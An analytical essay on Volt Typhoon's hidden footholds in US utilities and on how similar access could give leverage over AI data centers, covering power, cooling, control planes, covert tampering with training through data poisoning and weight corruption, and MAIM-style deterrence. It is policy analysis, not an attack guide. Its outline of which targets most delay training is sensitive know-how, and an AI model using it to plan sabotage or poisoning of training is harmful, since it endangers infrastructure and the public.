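# Sabotage access planted in peacetime as leverage over AI data centers and their power supply

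## Volt Typhoon and what access planted in advance means

Pre-positioned access is a hidden foothold that an intruder gains in a computer network in peacetime and keeps so that they could disrupt the network later. States seek this access in the systems that run a rival's electricity, water, telephones and ports, because a country most needs these services during a war or when one is close. The best documented example is the access gained by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its closest intelligence allies attribute to the Chinese state. Since 2023, those governments and several security companies have reported the group inside the networks of American utilities, telecommunications firms and transport operators, in some cases for years. They have not publicly blamed it for switching anything off.

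The companies that build the most advanced AI systems train and run them in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that need steady electricity and cooling. A foothold like Volt Typhoon's in such a data center, or in the grid that feeds it, would give a state latent leverage, meaning influence that comes from harm it could do but has not done. No case of sabotage access planted specifically in an AI data center is publicly known. The documented cases are in power companies, water systems and telecommunications networks, so applying them to data centers themselves is an argument by analogy.

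### One break-in, three purposes

An intruder in a utility's network may be there to steal information, to prepare for later disruption, or to disrupt operations immediately. Preparing means keeping access and learning how the plant works, while immediate disruption could mean opening breakers, stopping pumps or wiping computers. All three start with the same break-in, in which the intruder finds a weak device that faces the internet, gets an administrator's password and looks around. A defender who catches them at that stage has no good way to tell what they came to do.

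Spying and preparing for sabotage start to look different only after the intruder is inside. A spy in a defense contractor wants designs and email, and keeps returning for more. Someone preparing a blackout has little use for email and instead wants diagrams of the switchgear and passwords that will still work next year. Disruption itself is hard to mistake for anything else, as when attackers struck Poland's power grid in December 2025. Dragos, an industrial security company, blamed that attack on a group that overlaps with a Russian military intelligence unit, according to a news report reposted on SoylentNews.

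Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, is the usual example of spying. The security company Silent Push says the group probably operates under China's Ministry of State Security and has spied on the United States and more than 80 other countries. But DomainTools, another security company, argues in *Inside Salt Typhoon* that the same access could also serve as the technical foundation for wartime operations, which makes the contrast with Volt Typhoon less clear.

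An intruder can change the purpose of a foothold without changing anything the victim could see. Scholars of conflict call this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, in which an intrusion made for defense or spying can look to the victim like preparation for attack. The victim has to guess at intentions from small signs, and a government that guesses wrong either ignores a threat or treats routine espionage as the start of a war.

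It also matters where in the network the intruder is. A utility normally has an office network (information technology, or IT), which holds email, accounts and files, and operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and cooling systems. An intruder in the office network can read the manuals but cannot operate the equipment from there. Much of the argument about Volt Typhoon is over how often the group has crossed from IT to OT.

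### The campaign as it came to light

The first public account of Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* (24 May 2023), described a state-sponsored group based in China and active since mid-2021. The group had broken into organizations on Guam, a Pacific island territory where the US has a major military presence (Fortune, 2023), and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the group was developing ways to disrupt critical communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. But it also wrote that the behavior it had observed suggested the group intended "to perform espionage" and stay hidden for as long as possible (quoted in The CyberWire).

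Living off the land, the phrase in the post's title, means intruding with a network's own legitimate tools, which leaves little malware to find. Volt Typhoon signs in with stolen accounts and uses the administrators' own software, and Microsoft warned its customers that this could make the intrusions hard to detect and clean up. Anne An, a researcher at the security company Trellix, said in InformationWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Found Lurking in Critical Infrastructure for Years* that a week of data on APT10, another Chinese group, could easily show 200,000 detections worldwide, while a week on Volt Typhoon showed perhaps 1,000 or 2,000. Part of that gap may be because Volt Typhoon goes after fewer places.

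Governments made a much stronger claim nine months later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2024) announced the advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, on 7 February. While helping victims respond, the American agencies had confirmed break-ins to the IT networks of multiple critical infrastructure organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. They saw signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years, since early 2019 or before, which is more than two years earlier than the start date Microsoft had given.

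The agencies also concluded, with high confidence, that this was preparation to disrupt equipment and did not fit ordinary espionage. They gave several reasons, and almost everything officials have since said about Volt Typhoon's purpose is based on them.

Volt Typhoon's targets and behavior were odd for a spy. Some victims were small organizations with limited cybersecurity that provide critical services to larger ones or to key locations, and a small water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would spend years pursuing. Once the intruders had working accounts, they did very little except look around. Companies that had watched the group also reported that it went quiet after stealing passwords and took almost no data. The intruders returned to the same organizations over several years to check that their access still worked and to steal new credentials. In one network, they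 probably copied the central database of accounts from three different servers over four years.

Taken alone, none of this is conclusive, since a patient spy would also keep quiet and renew their passwords. The more telling evidence is what the group took when it did take something. In one confirmed case it collected diagrams and documentation for control systems, relays and switchgear, which are of limited use to anyone who does not mean to interfere with them. (A defender might want to know how a rival builds its substations, but that is a stretch as an explanation for a campaign of this length.)

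### The relays: KV botnet and Silent Train

Volt Typhoon also concealed its Chinese origin by passing its traffic through a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The KV botnet consisted mostly of Cisco and Netgear routers from homes and small offices, so old that their makers no longer supported them. Black Lotus Labs, the threat research team of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described the network publicly in December 2023 and found that several Chinese state-sponsored groups were using it. The operators noticed, and the part of the network that scanned for new targets went silent for about fifteen days after the publication, according to Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*.

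That same month the FBI and the Justice Department, with a court's authorization, deleted the botnet's malware from the routers and disconnected them from the devices that controlled them. They announced the operation at the end of January 2024, about a week before the joint advisory. InformationWeek put the number of routers in the hundreds; Black Lotus Labs has since written of thousands. The operation cleaned up the relays but did not remove the footholds inside utilities and telecommunications companies. Each victim still had to evict the intruders from its own network, which means finding their access and removing it.

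The group had a replacement under way by then. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October, dates the first consistent activity on a new relay system to November 2023, shortly before the first action against the KV botnet. Use of the new system rose after a second disruption. CISA and partners in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere had warned about the general method in April 2026, describing how Chinese groups, including Volt Typhoon, hide behind hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

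Silent Train has no fixed set of devices. For each operation, the group builds a chain of hijacked devices, uses it, cleans up after itself and abandons it. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* reports that the longest chains had six hops, with the last one inside the United States so that the victim saw what looked like domestic traffic. The lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could rebuild a chain from different devices in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. The researchers counted more than 27 classes of device, and the group consistently used particular types for particular positions in the chain. In early 2025, however, the group began to keep some business equipment in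 service for one to three months at a time, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*.

Horka concluded that there "isn't one network to take down". Lumen writes that it "quietly disrupted" Silent Train over the three years it was watching, but that seems to mean it blocked pieces of it and warned victims as they turned up. If the KV botnet operation were repeated, there would be very little to seize.

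Black Lotus Labs found that the group repeatedly used these chains to target the control plane, the management systems from which an operator configures many machines or sites at once. It tied Silent Train to four confirmed campaigns, and one likely one, that exploited zero-days, flaws for which no fix yet existed, in products of this kind. Four of the products manage wide-area networks or large fleets of computers for businesses. An intruder who controls such a system starts with an administrator's view of everything it manages, so they don't have to work through a company's network machine by machine, creating activity that defenders could detect. If the victim manages networks for other firms, that view can extend to its customers.

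Black Lotus Labs says its monitoring led to hundreds of victim notifications. The victims include government bodies, telecommunications and satellite providers, defense contractors, universities with military ties, and operators in water, energy, rail, aviation and emergency services. Volt Typhoon targeted Hawaii, California and Texas most. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) adds that there were two sources and that they were describing the past year or so.

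Horka warned that his team's observations are not a "complete census" of the group's activity, so the true number of victims could be much higher. But a notification can follow anything from a break-in caught within hours to a foothold held for several years. "Hundreds of victims" therefore does not imply that China could cut the power in hundreds of places.

### What investigators saw and what they inferred

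Investigators have seen the break-ins, stolen credentials, long waits and copied engineering documents, but they have had to infer the purpose. The inference is weaker for Silent Train than it was in the 2024 advisory because the victims are so mixed. Defense contractors and universities with military ties are likely targets for espionage, and the researchers found the group using the relays to remove data as well as to break in. The researchers infer from the pattern of sectors and states that the group is positioning itself for a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. That view is reasonable, and officials share it, but *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports from those same officials that the targets are useful both for gathering intelligence and for causing damage.

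The evidence is also much more extensive for office networks (IT) than for the systems that control equipment (OT). In the 2024 advisory, the agencies confirmed widespread access to IT. For OT, they had seen the group test its access, and in certain instances it had the ability to get in. In one confirmed case, it moved into a control system and was in a position to move into a second. At a water utility, the group spent nine months getting to a server next to the operational systems, where it found saved connections that the agencies said "potentially" gave it access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

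Later claims go further. Dragos tracks a group it calls Voltzite, which its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, describes as "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon. An earlier Dragos report, covered in Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*, contained no sign that Voltzite had shown actions or capabilities that could disrupt, degrade or destroy industrial systems. By early 2026, according to SoylentNews, Lee was telling reporters that the group had been getting "inside the control loop" at American utilities in 2025, and that nothing it took was useful for stealing intellectual property, only for disruption. Lee is well placed to know because his firm investigates these intrusions, but it also sells protection against them. In October 2026 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, made a similar but more general claim. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA,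 FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, he described actors affiliated with Beijing as embedding themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, in order to disrupt it at a time of their choosing.

Only a few cases have been described publicly in detail. One is an electric utility where, according to Security Magazine's *Chinese threat actor resided in US electric grid for almost one year*, investigators traced an intrusion that came to light in November 2023 back to February of that year. The total number of victims is unknown. The Record reports that American officials, when pressed for a number, said that any figure "is likely an underestimate". Volt Typhoon appears to have entered many office networks, reached the edge of the operational systems in several, and crossed into them in at least one case that the government has confirmed. The public evidence does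 not establish how much equipment it could operate today.

China's government publicly denies the Volt Typhoon allegations. Its foreign ministry dismissed the May 2023 disclosure as disinformation. In 2024 a Chinese state body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, published reports arguing that American agencies had made up the Volt Typhoon story and that the technical traces belonged to a criminal ransomware gang. US officials who met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in December 2024 came away with a different impression. The ransomware explanation also fits badly with what the agencies described, because such gangs lock up a victim's files and ask for money, while these intruders stayed for years and avoided doing anything a victim might notice. The Vanguard USA found no Chinese response to Silent Train in any of the reports it reviewed.

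### What a holder might want to deter

If the agencies are right that the access exists to disrupt, it could still serve very different purposes. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Compellence means using a threat to make a rival do something, or stop something already under way, and it is usually harder because the rival has to back down publicly. How useful planted access is for either depends heavily on what the holder wants to prevent.

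The simplest aim of planting access in advance is to deter an attack on one's own infrastructure. The threat is that if you black out our cities, we will black out yours. Both governments would recognize such an attack when it happened, and the punishment resembles the offense, which makes the threat easier to believe. If each side has such access and knows the other does too, they are in a mutual hostage situation, in which each can harm something the other values. Volt Typhoon's victims include ordinary water and power companies, which would fit this aim. Beijing denies having the access and has never publicly offered such a bargain.

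Another aim is to keep a rival out of a war. American officials and outside analysts most often ascribe this purpose to Volt Typhoon, and the locations support them, with Guam in the first disclosure and Hawaii in the latest. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) presents the campaign as espionage that analysts took to be positioning for a conflict over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. But China could use the access in two conflicting ways. It could hope that the prospect of blackouts and panic at home would make an American president think twice about intervening, but this deterrence works only if the president knows about the threat. Or it could plan to slow the movement of American forces once a war had begun by disrupting ports, railways and communications, in which case the access is worth most if nobody finds it beforehand.

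A crisis makes this tension worse. Defenders search their networks hardest when war looks likely, so whoever holds the access may soon lose it. This creates use-it-or-lose-it pressure, which could give the holder a reason to begin sabotage with access that was meant to discourage a war.

The third aim is specific to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They fear that one state might build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use it to gain lasting power over everyone else. Access planted in a rival's data centers or their power supply would be one way to carry out the threat.

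Deterring a bid for dominant AI differs from deterring an attack on a power grid or entry into a war, because those are distinct events. A bid for dominant AI is a long accumulation of chips, buildings and training runs, most of it indistinguishable from ordinary commerce. Governments would have to agree, or at least guess alike, on when it becomes intolerable. If the build-up has already begun, the threat is one of compellence, because it aims to make the rival stop. Sabotage would directly interrupt the bid as well as punish the rival, because a training run stops when it loses power, at least until the power comes back. A blackout in California, by contrast, would not by itself keep the US Navy in port. The holder of this kind of access might therefore value it more for carrying out sabotage than for making threats, and might prefer to use it quietly.

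Nobody has published evidence that Volt Typhoon sought access as leverage over AI data centers. The public record mentions computing facilities in only a few places. The agencies wrote in the 2024 advisory that access to operational systems could let the group interfere with heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms. Any data center has this weakness, but the agencies were writing about the victims' own server rooms. Cloud environments, which are rented computing, run in large data centers. The agencies suspected an attempt to move into one from a victim's network, but found no definitive link to Volt Typhoon.

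## What an intruder could hold at risk in AI data centers and their power supply

A large AI data center depends on much of the equipment that Volt Typhoon has studied in American utilities, such as breakers, transformers, pumps and the computers that run them. It also has systems that utilities lack, which manage tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and software that trains a model on those chips. The largest AI data center in operation is Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI puts its capacity at about 946 megawatts (MW), which is nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor, or the average use of about three-quarters of a million American homes.

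### Interruption and damage

The harm an intruder could do to the owner of such a site depends mostly on whether the equipment survives. If it does, the owner loses time. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model and everything needed to continue, and after a stoppage engineers load the last checkpoint and carry on. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch, or about one every three hours. More than 90% of the time still went to useful training. A blackout is worse than a failed chip because everything stops at once, but engineers recover from it in the same way.

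If the heaviest electrical equipment breaks, its owner can wait more than two years for a replacement. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid.

Waits for AI servers are shorter and vary with demand. Customers for Nvidia's H100 chip waited most of a year in 2023, but by early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months. An owner who lost a whole building of servers would probably wait longer than usual, because they would need tens of thousands of chips at once and would be competing with every other AI company for them.

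Breaking equipment from a distance is much harder than switching it off. Utilities install protective relays to disconnect a transformer or generator before it comes to harm, and an attacker would have to get past those as well. The best-known blackout caused by hackers did not depend on breaking any heavy equipment. In December 2015 intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. (The distributors needed months to repair their control systems, so customers recovered a good deal faster than the companies did.)

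### Electricity and cooling

Power reaches a data center over high-voltage lines and passes through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. An intruder who controlled the breakers there, or at a substation further up the line, could cut off the site's power, though operators would usually restore it within hours. A failed transformer could keep the site down for months. Utilities keep some spares and can sometimes reroute power, so the site would not necessarily have to wait the full 128 weeks for a replacement.

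How many other people lose power depends on where an intruder cuts the supply. Cutting it at a substation that serves only the data center affects no other customers, but lines higher up the grid also supply towns, hospitals and water plants, so an attack there would harm the public as well.

A data center can also disturb the grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability rules for the grid, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 prompted about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at nearly the same time, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand. Operators kept the system stable. Colossus 2 alone could remove nearly two-thirds as much demand.

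Some of the largest sites no longer rely on the grid alone. xAI feeds Colossus 2 partly from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and many operators install large batteries to smooth out the swings in demand from training. On-site power can keep a site running through a regional blackout, but it also adds operational technology, often with a remote connection for the manufacturer. If an intruder shut the turbines down without damaging them, the operator could restart them in hours or days. A wrecked turbine could take years to replace because manufacturers have long backlogs. Batteries are installed as hundreds of identical units, so they all share any design flaw. The harm would mostly stay on the site, apart from the risk of a battery fire.

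An operator has less time to react to a cooling failure than to a power failure. Modern AI chips run so hot that many sites pump liquid past them, and when the flow stops, the chips slow down and then switch themselves off within minutes at most. This protects the chips, so most cooling attacks would only interrupt work. Restarting the pumps would take hours, or perhaps days if staff had to check thousands of connections for leaks. Leaking coolant could ruin servers, and the operator would then have to wait for new chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposes MAIM, lists both chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants as targets for openly disruptive cyberattacks. Some data centers also depend on a city water supply for cooling, so an attack on the water utility would affect them as well as its other customers.

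A data center's building controls are the computers that set temperatures, detect smoke, lock doors and report on the power supply. An intruder in these systems could shut down cooling or give operators false readings, and operators who stopped trusting their instruments might switch the site off themselves. Staff can run a small building by hand for a while, but that seems doubtful for a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. The operator would probably need days to rebuild the controls from clean copies. Few outsiders would notice the outage unless the intruder could also reach other buildings that the same contractor maintained through the same connection.

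### The control plane and the training software

The control plane of a computing cluster assigns work to chips, installs software on servers and decides who may log in. An intruder with administrator rights there could lock the owner out, erase machines or delete stored checkpoints without touching the power supply. The chips would survive, but the owner could not safely restart until staff had worked out what the intruder had changed, which could plausibly take weeks. If the intruder had corrupted the firmware, the low-level software built into each machine, technicians might have to repair or replace servers by hand.

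It is hard to predict how many victims an attack on a cloud company would have, because these companies rent the same infrastructure to many customers and often manage several sites from shared systems. The harm could spread to hospitals, banks or government offices that have nothing to do with AI. An attack on a cluster that one company uses only for training would hurt almost nobody else.

Tampering with the training software could do damage without stopping anything. Hendrycks and colleagues list several methods, including poisoning the training data, corrupting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and disrupting the software that deals with faulty chips. They argue that training is unpredictable even without sabotage, which helps an attacker go unnoticed. Developers may blame a disappointing model on their own choices. Engineers could recover by going back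 to a checkpoint from before the tampering, but they would first have to suspect tampering and then find out when it began.

Covert tampering with training is also awkward to use as a threat, because it works best for the intruder if never mentioned, whereas a power cut is obvious at once. The MAIM paper's example of an escalation ladder places covert attacks that degrade training below cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants.

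### What an outage does to a 90-day training run

If a company trains a model in a single 90-day run at one site, a six-hour outage lengthens the run by about 0.3%, a five-day outage lengthens it by about 6%, and a six-month outage triples the run's length.

The company also loses the work done since the last checkpoint and needs time to restart the site. If the software saves a checkpoint every three hours, an outage destroys an hour and a half of work on average. Restarting a giant site takes longer than restarting a failed job, and my guess is 12 hours. The total delay is the outage plus the restart plus the lost work.

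| Time without power | Added by the outage alone | Total delay | Added in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.3% | 19.5 hours | 0.9% |
| 5 days | 5.6% | 5.6 days | 6.2% |
| 6 months (180 days) | 200% | 180.6 days | 200.6% |

When an outage is short, restarting a training run delays it more than the outage itself. Even so, an intruder would need about 37 six-hour outages to delay the run by a month, and the operator would start looking for the cause after the first or second.

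The two shorter outages would hardly matter between rivals a few months apart. Companies lose five days to ordinary mistakes, and a rival would struggle to see the difference from outside. But a six-month outage would put a company with a three-month lead three months behind, if its competitor kept going and the company had nowhere else to train. An outage that long would probably require broken equipment or a government that kept the site closed.

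Tampering could cause a delay of intermediate length. If an intruder corrupts a 90-day training run on day 40 and the engineers notice on day 70, they have to go back to day 40 and lose 30 days, a third of the run, without any loss of power. If they never notice, the company finishes on time with a worse model. This looks like the more serious threat to a close race, but it also has the least public evidence.

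The example treats training as one long job, which is increasingly a simplification. Companies also use their chips to serve customers, and a checkpoint does not help those customers during an outage. They improve finished models through further training, called post-training, which can need far less computing power than the original run (pre-training). Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, suggest that large pre-training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. But if a small amount of post-training on an existing model is enough for a dangerous capability, they write, other countries could find it very difficult to get early warning and intervene. A blackout would do little to stop work that fits in an ordinary data center.

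### One giant site or several

The six-month case is so severe partly because the company has only one site. Suppose it has a second site half as powerful, and the first fails on day 45. The company copies the last checkpoint across and does the remaining 45 days of work in 90, finishing 45 days late instead of 180. If it had split the run across four equal sites from the start and lost one on day 45, the other three would finish the remaining work in 60 days, about two weeks late. These figures ignore data transfer time and assume the company is willing to drop the other sites' existing work, but even so, a second site removes most of the leverage.

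Companies concentrate their computing anyway because chips working on one model must exchange data constantly, which is easier over short, fast connections. A giant site also needs only one construction project and one power contract. As a result, one substation may power a large part of a company's computing capacity, and access to it would be far more useful to a rival than access to an ordinary office park.

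Spreading the work across four sites with substations in different states protects against the loss of a transformer, but it helps much less against an intruder in the control plane. If the same administrators and login system run all four sites, a single foothold, such as a stolen administrator's password, may be enough to stop all of them. An intruder could also disrupt the links between sites.

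Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. The advice makes sense for bombs, but a remote site may be more vulnerable to cyberattacks on its power supply because it may depend on fewer lines and a weaker local grid. A rival could cut it off without causing a blackout elsewhere, and may be more willing to order such an attack if it expects few people outside the company to suffer.

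### What is known about actual exposure

Technology companies are the closest link to AI in the public evidence. Help Net Security reports that the victims of Silent Train, the relay network Volt Typhoon uses to hide its traffic, included IT firms and managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. The researchers thought the varied victims were alike in that each "offers access to broader networks, customers or essential operations". An AI company could well be a customer of one of these technology firms, but no published account identifies one that was.

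Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network equipment maker Cisco, published related findings on the same day about a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train's. The group broke into the controllers of a Cisco product that links a company's offices and sites, then installed its own malware, KeyDrift, to keep its access and copy encryption keys for the traffic between sites. The technique would be useful against a company that spreads its work over several data centers. But a separate system assigns work to AI chips, and an intruder would still have to reach it.

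Volt Typhoon targeted California, Texas and Hawaii more than any other states. The researchers point to the military bases, defense contractors, satellite operators and logistics networks there to explain this. California and Texas also have many data centers, and Texas has some of the largest new AI sites, but that would not explain the targeting of Hawaii, which has almost no AI industry.

The anonymous reports about the Energy Department are harder to assess. The department's national laboratories run several of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so access to them would matter for AI research as well as for nuclear weapons. But according to The Vanguard USA's summary of DiMolfetta, the sources said only that hackers had targeted the facilities and that several utilities had "Volt Typhoon-related issues". Hackers can target a facility without getting in, and an "issue" could be almost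 anything, so these accounts don't establish whether anyone reached OT.

A different Chinese group has breached the laboratories. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* describes an FBI affidavit about a group known as QTFY, which worked through a front company in Nanjing. In September 2024 it used previously unknown flaws in one vendor's products to get into the networks of three national laboratories. It also targeted utilities. The breach shows that Chinese hackers can get into the laboratories' networks, but officials treated the operation as espionage, and the article gives no sign that the group reached a supercomputer or tried to prepare for sabotage.

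The case is stronger for the grid that feeds the data centers. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, calls the evidence of Chinese pre-positioning strong. But most of the confirmed break-ins remain in office networks, and no public source has matched a compromised utility to a particular AI site. Someone with the victim list could do this fairly quickly by checking which utilities on it supply the large data centers.

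### Equipment from abroad

A manufacturer may already have a way in through the equipment it sells, whereas Volt Typhoon has to break in. The main worry is inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current the grid uses. Chinese companies make a large share of them, and many inverters have a connection that lets the maker monitor and update them.

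Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people, that American experts who take grid equipment apart for security checks had found communication devices missing from the product documents in some Chinese inverters. One source said the experts had also found such devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The sources did not name the manufacturers, and Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. An undocumented device could be a back door or an inexpensive component left off the documents by oversight. Without the brands or the number of machines examined, outsiders cannot tell whether such devices are common or limited to a few machines.

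The same report said that in November 2024 somebody in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. This required no hidden parts, as a company had apparently used its ordinary remote access. At an AI site with large batteries, ordinary remote access deserves at least as much attention as hidden connections.

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the bulk-power system, which consists of the grid's power plants and high-voltage lines. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lists data centers and AI among the reasons. Trump argued that their growth had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity and had worsened the consequences of an attack. He wrote that foreign equipment "might have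 digital backdoors", but the order cites no case in which anyone found one.

The order lets the energy secretary block the purchase, import or installation of foreign-made equipment if the supplier has ties to a designated country and the deal poses an undue risk. It covers software, maintenance and remote access as well as hardware. It applies to suppliers tied to any of 24 countries, but only China among them sells the American power industry a wide range of equipment (Martin, 2026, *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*). The detailed rules are due within 120 days, by 24 December 2026.

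The secretary may require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment already in service, but must first consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available. Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* led with this power because it could be expensive. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) contrasts the order, which addresses whether such equipment can be used at all, with a Texas law that deals mainly with remote access to it.

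The order's effect on an AI data center itself is less clear. Its list of covered equipment includes transformers, inverters, battery storage, backup generators, industrial control systems and backup power supplies for critical infrastructure. But the order applies only to items used in the substations, control rooms and power stations of the bulk-power system, and it excludes local distribution. It probably covers a site's own high-voltage substation. The list does not include cooling plant, building controls or servers.

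The order also cites a risk unrelated to hacking, that a foreign supplier could stop selling. A country that builds the replacement transformers could make a six-month outage much longer by refusing to ship them. The ban may increase this risk before reducing it, because buyers who already wait more than two years for a transformer will have fewer factories to order from.

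## The case that planted access deters

Deterrence can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment threatens to hurt an attacker somewhere else, as when a state promises to answer a blackout with a blackout. Denial convinces the attacker that the attempt will fail. Access planted in a rival's grid is mainly useful for punishment. Access planted in its AI data centers could also work by denial, because nobody can finish an AI project without power and working chips. Denial is more demanding than punishment because it has to stop the project, not just hurt the rival enough.

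### Answering a blackout with a blackout

American strategists' best-known idea about cyberattacks, "mutually assured disruption", applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to infrastructure. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower would strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Department of Homeland Security official, describes the cyber version in *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy* (2024). China would leave the lights on in New York because the US could turn them off in Beijing. That threat required the US to be ready to disrupt Chinese infrastructure, and planted access is one of the few ways to do so at short notice.

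Supporters can point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja make this point in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), though they attribute the absence of such an attack to American generals' hints that a sufficiently destructive one could bring a nuclear response. This is weak evidence either way, because China and the US have not been at war, and a government has little reason to black out a country it is at peace with.

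Harding (2026) told Congress in January that American deterrence in cyberspace is "absent". She said China, Russia, Iran and North Korea treat low-level cyberattacks as acceptable and effective. This is compatible with the supporters' claim. Intruders lose almost nothing by breaking in, so fear of retaliation could prevent a large blackout without stopping Volt Typhoon from getting into water companies.

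Rosenzweig doubts that it would prevent the blackout either. The scale of Volt Typhoon suggests to him that China has made disruption part of its war plans, and the threat of mutual disruption doesn't deter a side that no longer finds a large blackout unthinkable. He guesses that China may have reached that point because it trusts its defenses, thinks the US depends more on infrastructure than China does, or has decided that it could bear the damage.

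Unequal dependence would matter for AI as well, because the US has more AI computing power than China and would lose more if each side knocked out the other's data centers. The US could retaliate against other targets, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the lack of a clear American policy for deterring sabotage of AI systems as a significant gap. It recommends committing to specific responses, such as sanctions. Until the US makes such a commitment, a rival has to guess how it would respond to an attack on an American data center.

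It is also not obvious that Washington accepts the mutual hostage arrangement that this kind of deterrence depends on. The National Cyber Strategy of March 2026 promises to deter attackers by imposing consequences on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* concluded that President Trump should tell Xi Jinping that the US would no longer tolerate adversaries holding civilian infrastructure hostage. An earlier Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Biden should assure China of excess utilities destruction in war*, argued for keeping the arrangement and threatening China with far greater damage than it could do to the US.

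### Keeping a rival out of a war

Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the fullest explanation of why China wanted to be able to disrupt American infrastructure. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) draws on hundreds of Chinese-language sources and interviews with more than 50 Chinese experts. She starts with the problem of how a nuclear-armed state can put military pressure on a nuclear-armed rival without starting a nuclear war. The US has relied on conventional forces strong enough to win outright, while Russia and Pakistan threaten to use nuclear weapons first. In the 1990s, China was too weak to beat the US in a conventional war, and its leaders doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

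China instead prepared to threaten serious harm with cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and precise conventional missiles. Cunningham calls this strategic substitution. Such weapons are less destructive than nuclear ones, so a threat to use them is easier to believe, and China could acquire them much faster than it could catch up with the American military. Using them would also leave the US to decide whether to start a nuclear war in response.

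Two crises drove the decisions. China decided to build up its conventional missiles during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when the US deployed aircraft carriers off Taiwan. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US said it was an accident, but many Chinese leaders believed it was deliberate. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the military to urgently find more leverage. Chinese military writers at the time judged that cyberattacks would put heavy pressure on a country as dependent on computers as the US, and that preparing them would be quick and cheap.

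China's military at first gave its hackers considerable freedom. Around 2010 its leaders began to worry about their own growing dependence on computers and the blowback from a careless attack, and between 2012 and 2014 they tightened control. They also moved from brinkmanship, which frightens a rival by letting events slip out of control, to what Cunningham calls calibrated escalation, in which leaders raise the pressure in deliberate steps. This may be better evidence for mutually assured disruption than the absence of blackouts, because China's vulnerability changed its behavior. But the change was in who could order an attack, and China kept preparing to carry out attacks.

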